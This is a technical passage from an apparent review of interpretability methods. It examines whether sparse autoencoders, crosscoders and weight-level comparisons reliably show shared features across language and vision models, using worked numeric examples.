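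In GPT-2, the unstable latents did occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of about 0.6 of the layer's dimensions instead of 0.8. That is still far more dimensions than a plane has, and two sets spread over more than half of the dimensions would overlap a lot by chance. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents also accounted well for those of another dictionary, which is more persuasive. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows one way instability can arise, but does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

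When SAEs were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of their latents could still get high scores, but hardly any latents were stable across seeds. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### More data, more agreement

Disagreement may also mean that the SAEs haven't had enough data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. These are their results for two kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents over a batch of inputs):

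| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The reconstructions were good much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues ran the model on the reconstructed activations and scored how well it predicted text, where 1 means as well as with the layer's original activations and 0 means as badly as with them set to zero. Averaged over the BatchTopK configurations, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored only 0.007 below the reference. So a researcher who stopped training once the reconstruction looked good could end up with a dictionary that shares almost no latents with the reference.

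The share of matched latents depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Pythia-160M with 50 million tokens, it was 62% at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7.

The dictionaries in this study may also have shared a seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights. The matched latents that Paulo and Belrose list, from SAEs with different seeds, have unrelated numbers. If the seeds were the same, the experiment isolates the effect of data, and SAEs with different seeds might agree even less at these budgets.

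Fifty million tokens is little compared with the billions in the seed studies, so agreement would probably have kept rising with more training. But more data alone doesn't seem to be enough for full agreement, because when Gerasimov and colleagues extended their SAE training to ten billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

### No canonical features, or an unreliable method

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a layer's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, there is no single correct set of latents, just as there is no single correct way to divide a country into regions. Feature splitting fits this view well, since the number of base64 latents depends on the size of the dictionary, and so does the finding that larger dictionaries agree less.

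The alternative is that models do have definite features, but SAEs find them unreliably. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover and smaller ones summarise. Paulo and Belrose themselves trace the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can get stuck. This is a property of the method, not the model. The increase in agreement with more data also supports this view. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, started new SAEs from those that reappeared most often, and trained them briefly. The new dictionaries were much more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before, so accurate reconstruction doesn't require instability. However, some of the latents drifted towards less stable directions during the extra training, which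 suggests that those directions are of some use.

Choosing the most stable kind of SAE would not settle the question. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with the L1 penalty, against 9.8% in TopK SAEs with about as many active latents. But the L1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. A stable method can also make the same error every time.

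Both views are probably right about different latents. About half of the GPT-2 latents reappeared in nearly every run, which would be surprising if the division were arbitrary. For others, there may be no fact about which directions within a shared subspace are the real ones. More data wouldn't help with these, and Ghosh and colleagues' theorem that dictionaries converge wouldn't cover them, because it assumes that the best dictionary is unique.

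### Agreement within one model as the ceiling

A similarity score for two models means little without the score for two dictionaries of the same model. If two SAEs for one layer of Pythia share only 42% of their latents, then 40% shared between two models would be a very good result, but someone who expected 100% would take it as evidence against universality.

Researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each model from different seeds, measure the agreement within each model, and treat it as the ceiling for agreement between the models, using the same measure for both. Wang and colleagues' 0.81 can serve as a ceiling for their correlations between models, but the 42% can't, because it is based on cosines between directions, which have no direct meaning across two models that use different directions for everything. The dictionaries should also be the same size and be trained on the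 same amount of data, since both affect agreement.

A ceiling needs a floor as well. If $s_{\text{null}}$ is the score expected when there is no real correspondence, a natural summary is

$$\frac{s_{\text{between}}-s_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{within}}-s_{\text{null}}},$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the models agree as well as two dictionaries for one model do. For Pythia and Mamba, $s_{\text{between}}$ is 0.74 and $s_{\text{within}}$ is 0.81. If the floor were 0.3, the models would reach 86% of the possible agreement, but if it were 0.6 they would reach only 67%. SAEs trained on a model with random weights could supply the floor. A full comparison would also need the ceiling for Mamba, which might be lower than the one for Pythia.

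The same reasoning applies to individual latents. Suppose a dictionary for model A has 10,000 latents, of which 5,200 are stable across seeds, and that 3,900 of the stable latents and 600 of the others have a match in model B. The match rate is 45% overall but 75% among the stable latents. An unstable latent with no match in model B provides almost no evidence about B, because it would probably have had no match in another dictionary for A either. A stable latent without a match is much more informative, especially if it is missing from several dictionaries for B. A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, avoids the matching step, but researchers would still need to check which of its latents reappear when it is trained from other seeds.

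Focusing on stable latents biases the comparison towards common, easily found features. In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. A safety researcher may care most about a rarely active feature, such as one for deception, and the within-model check could show that SAEs are too unreliable to determine whether two models share it.

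## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

When a single dictionary is trained on two models, researchers don't have to match latents between separate dictionaries. But the training favors latents that work for both models, so it may produce some of the agreement that researchers find.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once. The sets can come from different layers or different models. To compare models A and B, a researcher runs the same text through both and records the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of one layer in each. Each model has its own encoder, and each latent adds up what the two encoders contribute:

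$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^A\cdot x^A+w_i^B\cdot x^B+b_i\big).$$

Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared latents:

$$\hat x^A=b^A+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x^B=b^B+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B.$$

Training adjusts both encoders and both decoders together to minimise a joint loss:

$$\lVert x^A-\hat x^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat x^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

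Suppose a text contains a citation, A's encoder contributes 1.2 to some latent, B's contributes 0.8, and the constant is zero. The latent's activation is then 2, so the decoders add $2d_i^A$ to the reconstruction for A and $2d_i^B$ to the reconstruction for B. The two directions can be completely different, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

A crosscoder learns a direction in each model for every latent, so researchers don't have to match latents after training. In theory, they could get the same result by grouping the latents of separate SAEs, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

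A joint dictionary groups two features into one latent if they fire on the same inputs, but many different but correlated features do too. The latent has a single activation for both models, so researchers can't check the match by correlating activations, as they do with separate dictionaries.

### Relative decoder norm

Researchers usually decide whether a latent belongs to both models by comparing the lengths of its two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm for model A is

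$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A latent's relative norm is 1 if only model A's reconstruction uses it, 0 if only model B's does, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. A latent with norms of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a relative norm of 0.9, so it is nearly exclusive to A.

The definitions vary a little between papers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the norms by the larger norm before rescaling, which gives 0.94 for the same latent. It counts latents above 0.9 as exclusive and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) uses the formula above with a cut-off of 0.95, so it wouldn't count this latent as exclusive.

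Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. The shared latents are weak evidence of universality because one model was fine-tuned from the other.

Because the two models have a common origin, a direction should mean roughly the same thing in both, so researchers can compare $d_i^A$ with $d_i^B$ directly. They can't do this with independently trained models. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth. Some of these latents may instead each cover two different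 features that fire together.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share latents, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model grouped separately from those of the other two. They describe all this work as preliminary.

### Why one latent can cover two features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why the joint loss favours shared latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder directions instead of one, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is about twice that of a latent that serves only one model. A dictionary with too few latents for all the features will therefore use them mainly for features the models share.

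Two correlated features can provide this double benefit just as two analogues can. Take the fur detector and the dog detector from the first section, put the fur detector in model A and the dog detector in model B, and let each be either 0 or 1. Suppose that a latent fires exactly when the fur detector does. It reconstructs the fur detector perfectly. The dog detector fires on 950 of the 1,100 patches where the latent is active and on 50 of the other 8,900, so B's best reconstruction is about 0.86 when the latent is active and 0.01 when it isn't. This accounts for 80% of the dog detector's variance. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the decoder norms are 1 in A and 0.86 in B, and the relative norm is

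$$\frac{1}{1+0.86}\approx0.54.$$

This is well within the range for shared latents. A second latent, just for dogs, would recover only the remaining 20% of one detector's variance, so a small dictionary would probably reconstruct more if that latent were used for something else. A latent with a norm near 0.5 helps to reconstruct both models, but it may not represent the same feature in each.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found evidence that real crosscoders have too few latents. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things, which suggests that each had to cover several features to be worth including. They reproduced the difference in artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. In another simulation, they varied how often corresponding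 features fired together in the two models, and the crosscoder assigned exclusive latents to those that rarely fired together. Whether a latent is shared or exclusive therefore seems to depend on how often features fire together, which is the wrong criterion for separating analogues from correlates.

### Shared features that look exclusive

Crosscoders can also make shared features look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model were not. They attribute this to two effects of the L1 penalty.

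They call the first Complete Shrinkage. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, the penalty can reduce the weaker decoder direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model whenever it occurs. For a feature of strength $c$, the best reconstruction $s$ minimises $(c-s)^2+\lambda s$, so $s=\max(c-\lambda/2,\,0)$. With $\lambda=0.4$, this is 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.83.

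In the second, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with a separate latent for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for one latent with two decoder directions as for two latents with one direction each, so it does not prevent this. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, each supposedly exclusive to one of the two models, whose directions were identical.

They developed Latent Scaling to detect both effects. For a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly exclusive latent and near 1 for a feature equally present in both models. To distinguish the two effects, they compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, because a shrunken feature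 remains in the error, while a decoupled one is in the reconstruction, under other latents.

The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise decoder norms. It limits how many latents can be active, so two latents for one feature would use up two of the available places. Most of the latents that looked exclusive to one model in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported this. They ranked 3,176 chat latents from each crosscoder by relative norm, added either the top or bottom half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. For the L1 crosscoder, the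 top half did no better than the bottom half.

These results show that counting exclusive latents can seriously underestimate how much two models share. But Minder and colleagues focused on the chat model's exclusive latents and left the shared ones largely unexplored, so they don't show how often a shared latent covers two different features.

### Crosscoders for different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to models that don't descend from one another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair tokenize text differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first aligned stretches of text that both tokenizers could represent.

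The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into three sets before training: one for model A, one for model B, and one for both. Latents in A's set cannot contribute to B's reconstruction, so the loss can't push them towards becoming shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, this design found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared features that it placed in an exclusive set.

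To test exclusivity in the real models without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered both models, adding the original direction to one model's activations and the translation to the other's, and had Claude rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. Claude rated the behaviour completely different more often for latents from the dedicated sets than for the 500 most extreme latents for each model in a standard crosscoder. Those extreme latents had an average relative norm of only 0.89 on the Llama side, so even 0.9 is unusual when the models are unrelated.

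Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. But most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The latent for the Party's positions appeared in all five training runs of the Llama–Qwen comparison, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower ones about China in two or three. They also stress that a latent's exclusivity applies to a particular representation, so Llama may well know about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

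The design is less helpful for measuring universality. Researchers set the size of each exclusive set in advance, so the proportion of shared latents is assumed rather than measured. The shared latents are still trained with the joint loss and can still combine correlated features.

The best evidence about the shared set comes from a transfer experiment. Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions, found without a dictionary, that make Llama sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucination. For each one, they found the shared latents with the most similar Llama directions and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. Adding the translated sycophancy direction to Qwen's activations made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This would be hard to explain if the shared latents had unrelated meanings in the two models. But the translation averages over several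 latents, so it could still work if some of them were correlates.

### Universal sparse autoencoders for vision

In an ordinary crosscoder, both models contribute to every latent's activation. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate encoder for each model, which uses only that model's activations. At each training step, they pick one model at random, encode its activations, and use the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of every model. Each latent then has a separate activation for each model, which researchers can compare.

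One study trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three vision models with different training objectives. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labeled ImageNet images. Latents computed from one model's activations could partly reconstruct the activations of the others.

To see whether latents were equally active in all three models, Thasarathan and colleagues calculated a normalised entropy,

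$$H_i=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}p_i^m\log p_i^m,$$

where $p_i^m$ is model $m$'s share of all the occasions on which latent $i$ fires. The entropy is 1 if the latent fires equally often in each model and about 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third. More than 1,000 latents were at the peak near 1, and there was a second peak around 0.6.

Equal frequency is weak evidence, since a latent could fire on 1,000 image patches in one model and 1,000 different patches in another. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a latent that fired in one model fired in all three on the same patch. The proportion was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP, but between 50% and 80% for the hundred or so most important latents. They conclude that the most important latents are also highly universal, partly because the number of times a latent fired in all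 three models correlated with its contribution to the reconstruction. Some of that correlation is expected, because a latent that fires often has more chances both to fire in all three models and to contribute to the reconstruction.

They also trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for the universal latents in it. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, they found 38% of the universal latents in the SAE for ViT, 26% in the one for DINOv2 and 23% in the one for SigLIP. They suggest that joint training discovers features that separate training may miss. But two SAEs trained on the same model also differ in many of their latents, and some of the unmatched universal latents could be mixtures that exist only because of the joint loss.

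Their most useful test for this purpose is a form of feature visualisation that generates one image per model for each latent. The images for curves and other simple shapes looked similar across models, except that DINOv2's shapes were larger. For a latent that seemed to represent brown grass, some models' images also contained birds. The latent could cover two correlated features, since grass and birds often appear in the same photographs, or it could be one feature that each model represents slightly differently.

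### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. On each stretch of text, 128 latents are active. The four models' encoders jointly determine which ones in half of the training steps, and a single model's encoder does so in the other half, so the dictionary can later run on any one model by itself. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as SAEs trained separately on each model.

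Ognev and colleagues ran each model's encoder alone and compared the results, because good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents correspond. On average, 59 of the 128 active latents were the same in all four models. The typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, and the correlations were 1.8 times as high as for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. Of the 50 tokens that activated a latent most strongly in each model, about 31 were typically the same in all four.

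The training objective directly rewards choosing the same latents across models and giving them similar activations, as the paper acknowledges. Ognev and colleagues put more weight on whether a latent means the same thing in each model, which the objective doesn't reward directly. They had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether descriptions that were clear for one model also worked for the others. Many did, with an average clarity of 0.85, but only 17% of the descriptions were clear enough to be included in this test. Meaning also isn't fully independent of the training objective. If a latent's strongest activations fall on the same texts in each model, one description will usually fit all the models, even if the latent covers two correlated features.

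The latents' effects on the output were less consistent across models. Scores for how well each latent's direction steers the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. In some cases, steering pushed all four models towards the same concept. The same latent also promoted similar words in different models far more than mismatched latents did. But latents that detect particular tokens never steered the output. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the latents' functions align only partially across models.

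They also searched for latents representing concepts from 13 families, using eight pairs of texts per concept that differed only in whether the concept was present. A latent had to respond more strongly to the text with the concept in all four models, and its strongest activations on other texts had to confirm the interpretation. They discarded latents that followed a correlated topic. Most candidates failed, but six survived, including one that responds to the same kind of evaluation in two languages. This test is much more demanding than a correlation over ordinary text, because each pair holds the topic roughly constant.

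Ognev and colleagues then left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's latents agreed with the others as well as they had in joint training. The frozen dictionary also fitted Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from an unrelated developer, about as well as that model's own SAE did. A model added later can't have influenced which features the dictionary contains, which rules out one source of artificial agreement. But its encoder learns to reproduce the latents that the earlier models select, so good agreement may show only that the new model contains the necessary information somewhere in the layer, not that it has the same features.

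### How to expose a merged latent

If a shared latent represents fur in one model and dogs in another, the two models' encoders should activate it differently on pictures of bears and hairless dogs. Researchers could test this by running each encoder separately on such pictures, which is straightforward with the last two methods.

A latent might activate on the same inputs in both models even though its direction represents something different in each. Model B could contain information about fur elsewhere in the same layer, and its encoder could use this to activate the latent for bears, even though the latent's direction in B represents dogs. Examining the reconstruction errors would therefore help too. In the earlier example, B's reconstruction of the dog detector is 0.86 on every patch with fur. This is slightly too low for furry dogs, where the correct value is 1, and far too high for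 bears and rugs, where it is 0. For dogs without visible fur, the reconstruction is too low by about 0.99. The errors for a true analogue shouldn't depend so strongly on one property, in this case visible fur.

Interventions don't use the encoders. Researchers could remove the latent's direction from each model's activations in turn and check whether the same outputs change, again using pictures of bears and hairless dogs.

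These checks work on one latent at a time. To estimate how common merged latents are, researchers could train dictionaries on models chosen to differ in known features. Artificial activations would be the easiest place to start. Two simulated models could have 100 features each and none in common, with each feature in one model paired with a feature in the other at a known correlation between 0.5 and 0.95. The crosscoder would then be wrong whenever it labeled a latent as shared. Repeating this with dictionaries of different sizes would show how strong a correlation has to be before the features merge, and whether a larger dictionary separates them.

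A more realistic version would use two small image classifiers, one trained to recognise fur on any object and the other to recognise dogs with or without fur. The researcher would train the crosscoder on photographs where fur and dogs usually occur together, then test its shared latents on photographs where they don't. Each classifier might also learn some of the other's feature, so the researcher would first have to check what each represents. Models with random weights would be easier to obtain but less informative, because they wouldn't contain the learned, correlated features that make the problem difficult.

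## Comparing the weights themselves

If a latent represents fur in one network and dogs in another, its connections to earlier and later features should differ between the two, even if its activations on ordinary photographs don't. Comparing weights can therefore distinguish some correlated features that comparing activations can't, and the *Zoom In* standard also requires it. But researchers can't compare two networks' weight matrices directly, because matrices that look different can compute the same function.

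### Why raw weights don't line up

Consider two small networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons that use the ReLU, and one output:

| Weight | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden neuron 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 to hidden neuron 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Input 1 to hidden neuron 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 to hidden neuron 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Hidden neuron 1 to output | 5 | −4 |
| Hidden neuron 2 to output | −4 | 5 |

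Network B is network A with its two hidden neurons swapped. Every weight differs between the two networks, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.96. If both inputs are 1, A's hidden activations are 1 and 4, and its output is $5\times1-4\times4=-11$. B's hidden activations are 4 and 1, and its output is $-4\times4+5\times1=-11$. The outputs match on every other input too, because both networks add the same two contributions.

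The neurons in a 512-neuron hidden layer can be arranged in 512! orders, which is more than $10^{1166}$, and the network computes the same function with any of them. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged.

Permutation alignment deals with the ordering. The researcher looks for the order of B's neurons that best matches A's, rearranges B's neurons together with all their weights, and only then compares the matrices. One way to find the order is the one-to-one matching of activations that Li and colleagues used. Another is to use the weights themselves. If $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, the best order is the permutation matrix $P$ that minimises

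$$\lVert W_1^A-PW_1^B\rVert^2+\lVert W_2^A-W_2^BP^{\top}\rVert^2.$$

In a deeper network, the order of the neurons in one layer affects how the next layer's weights compare, so a simple procedure is to reorder the neurons one layer at a time and repeat until nothing changes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses such permutations to merge models.

Choosing the order from the weights will make even two unrelated networks look somewhat alike, because it picks the best of $10^{1166}$ orders. The result therefore needs a baseline from unrelated networks aligned the same way. Choosing the order from activations and keeping the weights for the test is cleaner.

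Permutation alignment also assumes that each neuron has a counterpart, but only a few percent of the neurons in GPT-2 had a close match in other seeds. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) models the neurons in a layer as random draws from a distribution that training determines. Under this model, few close matches are expected, because two training runs draw different neurons from the same distribution and no reordering can match them up.

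### Weights between features

Researchers can avoid the problem of ordering by measuring the connections between features instead of neurons. Let $d$ be the output direction of an earlier feature, which is the pattern it adds to its layer's activations when it is active. Let $e$ be the input direction of a later feature, which is the pattern that activates it. In a sparse autoencoder these are the decoder direction of the earlier latent and the encoder direction of the later one. If $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers, the feature-level weight is

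$$e\cdot W\cdot d.$$

One more unit of the earlier feature adds $d$ to the earlier layer. This adds $Wd$ to the later layer's input, which raises the later feature's input by $e\cdot Wd$.

Suppose $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$, $e=(1,\,0)$, and the two rows of $W$ are $(1,\,2)$ and $(3,\,0)$. The feature-level weight is $1\times0.6+2\times0.8=2.2$. If we swap the two earlier neurons, $d$ becomes $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and the first row of $W$ becomes $(2,\,1)$. The feature-level weight is now $2\times0.8+1\times0.6$, which is again 2.2. More generally, let $P$ reorder the earlier neurons and $Q$ the later ones. Then $d$ becomes $Pd$, $e$ becomes $Qe$, $W$ becomes $QWP^{\top}$, and

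$$(Qe)^{\top}(QWP^{\top})(Pd)=e^{\top}(Q^{\top}Q)W(P^{\top}P)d=e^{\top}Wd,$$

because reordering the neurons and then restoring the original order has no effect. The same argument works if $P$ and $Q$ are rotations, so the feature-level weight doesn't depend on which neurons happen to carry a feature.

The feature-level weight depends on the units in which the features are measured. An autoencoder could represent the same feature with activations twice as large and a decoder direction half as long, which would halve the weight from that feature to a later one. A sensible correction is to multiply each weight by the typical activation of the earlier feature and divide it by that of the later one.

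The formula also covers only a direct, linear connection. If an attention head or another layer of neurons lies between the two features, the effect of one on the other depends on the input, so no single number describes it. Even a direct connection can be irrelevant if the two features never occur together. The weight between them may then be an accident of how the network packs many directions into one layer, like the noisy effects on implausible tokens that Bricken and colleagues found. Weights between features that are often active on the same inputs deserve more attention.

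### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Tokens are a useful fixed reference for comparing weights in a language model. The model's first matrix, the embedding, gives each token a direction, and its last matrix, the unembedding, scores every next token. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use both matrices to work out a latent's role without running the model on any text. Multiplying the latent's encoder direction by the embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate it. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding shows which output tokens it promotes, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons. Liu and Deng also pass the decoder direction through the next layer's attention heads to see whether the latent changes what a position attends to or how much attention that position receives.

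These quantities are similar to feature-level weights, but with a token or an attention head in place of one of the two features. If two models use the same tokenizer, researchers could compare the token scores of two latents without aligning any neurons. Liu and Deng instead compare how common different kinds of latent are at each depth. They call a latent "semantic" if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens and its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings.

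About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models were semantic when measured by output tokens, with more of them in the first and last layers than in the middle. Input tokens gave a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two measures gave different patterns. By output tokens, hardly any early latents were semantic, but the share rose to over 50% in the final layer. By input tokens, the share was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the network. Liu and Deng attribute this to Gemma-2 using the same matrix for the embedding and unembedding, while Llama-3.1 uses two. A researcher who compared early latents only by the tokens they promote might therefore conclude that the two models have different features, when the models may only connect the same features to the vocabulary differently.

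They checked the predictions about output tokens by ablation. In each layer they tested, they took 100 semantic latents, set each one to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of its top token. The control for each was a non-semantic latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of the pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The way they selected the latents almost guarantees a large direct effect, but the ablation also shows that later layers don't cancel it.

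This method could help characterise latents, particularly those near the input or output, before a comparison between models. It is less suited to the middle of a circuit, where features mostly connect to other features. Comparing those connections requires several features in each model.

### A test with shuffled labels

Suppose a researcher has characterised three earlier features and two later ones in model A, and has found candidates for all five in model B without looking at the weights. The feature-level weights between them are:

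| Connection | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fur to dogs | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Legs to dogs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wheels to dogs | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Fur to cars | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Legs to cars | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Wheels to cars | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. To find out how unusual this is, the researcher shuffles the feature labels in model B, so the feature labelled "fur" might become "wheels" and the one labelled "dogs" might become "cars". The weights in B stay attached to their features, so new labels put them in different rows of the table. The researcher computes the correlation for every possible labelling, and the $p$-value is the share of labellings that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

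There are $3!\times2!=12$ labellings, including the real one. The real labelling gives the highest correlation, so $p=1/12\approx0.083$. The weights agree almost perfectly, but with only 12 labellings even a perfect correlation would miss the conventional 5% level. With four features in each layer, there are $4!\times4!=576$ labellings and $p$ can be as low as 0.0017.

| Earlier features | Later features | Labellings | Lowest possible $p$ |
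|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 4 | 576 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 5 | 14,400 | 0.00007 |

This is one reason to characterise several features instead of just one. Adding layers also helps, because three layers with four features each have $24^3=13{,}824$ possible labellings, and a wrong label in the middle layer disturbs the weights on both sides.

A low $p$-value doesn't show that every label is right. In the example, swapping "fur" and "legs" in model B only lowers the correlation from 0.98 to 0.93, because both features excite the dog feature and inhibit the car feature. The next-best labelling scores 0.68. The test is therefore much better at distinguishing fur from wheels than fur from legs. If the researcher had mistaken a fur detector in B for a dog detector, its weights might still resemble those of A's dog detector more than those of a car detector, and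 the whole set of labels could pass.

Researchers can address this by including the likely correlates among the features. If both models contain a fur detector and a dog detector in the same layer, researchers should include both pairs and check how far the agreement falls when they swap only those two labels. Shuffling only among similar features, such as different animal parts, makes the test harder in the same way. It also deals with the problem that some features may have large weights to everything. If wheel detectors have large weights in both models for some uninteresting reason, the weights will agree better under the real labelling than under most unrestricted shuffles, even if the other connections don't match.

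Researchers must also choose the features without using their weights. If they try several candidates for "fur" in model B and keep the one whose connections look most like model A's, they have to repeat that search for every shuffled labelling.

### Do matched activations already imply matched weights?

One might object that comparing the weights is redundant, because if the earlier features have the same activations in both models, and so do the later ones, then the weights between them must also be the same.

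For a linear layer this can be exactly right. Let $x$ be the list of earlier feature activations, identical in both models, and let the later feature be $a\cdot x$ in model A and $b\cdot x$ in model B. The average squared difference between the two later features is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a\cdot x-b\cdot x)^2\big]=(a-b)^{\top}C\,(a-b),$$

where $C$ contains the average products of the earlier features. If the later features agree on every input, the left side is zero. If in addition none of the earlier features is a weighted combination of the others, the right side can be zero only when $a=b$. The activations then determine the weights completely.

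The argument can fail if any earlier feature that contributes lacks a match. Suppose the dog feature in model A is the sum of fur and legs. Model B has the same fur feature, but its leg feature is for furry legs, equal to legs plus half of fur. Model B can compute the same dog feature by adding half of fur to this. The activations of the fur and dog features are then identical in the two models, but the weight from fur to dogs is 1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. A researcher who had missed the furry-leg feature would learn from the weights that the models differed.

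Strong correlations between features can make different computations look alike, even if no feature is missing. Suppose fur and legs both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.95. Model A computes its dog feature as 0.9 times fur plus 0.1 times legs, and model B does the reverse. The two dog features correlate at 0.97, which most researchers would count as an excellent match, although one depends mostly on fur and the other on legs. Fur and legs vary together in ordinary photographs, so the activations contain little information about which one each model relies on. Comparing the weights can reveal the difference, as can testing the models on pictures of rugs and hairless dogs, where fur and legs appear separately.

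Matches between real networks are never exact, and a dictionary always leaves part of a layer's activity unexplained. So comparing the weights usually adds some evidence, but less than an entirely separate experiment would.

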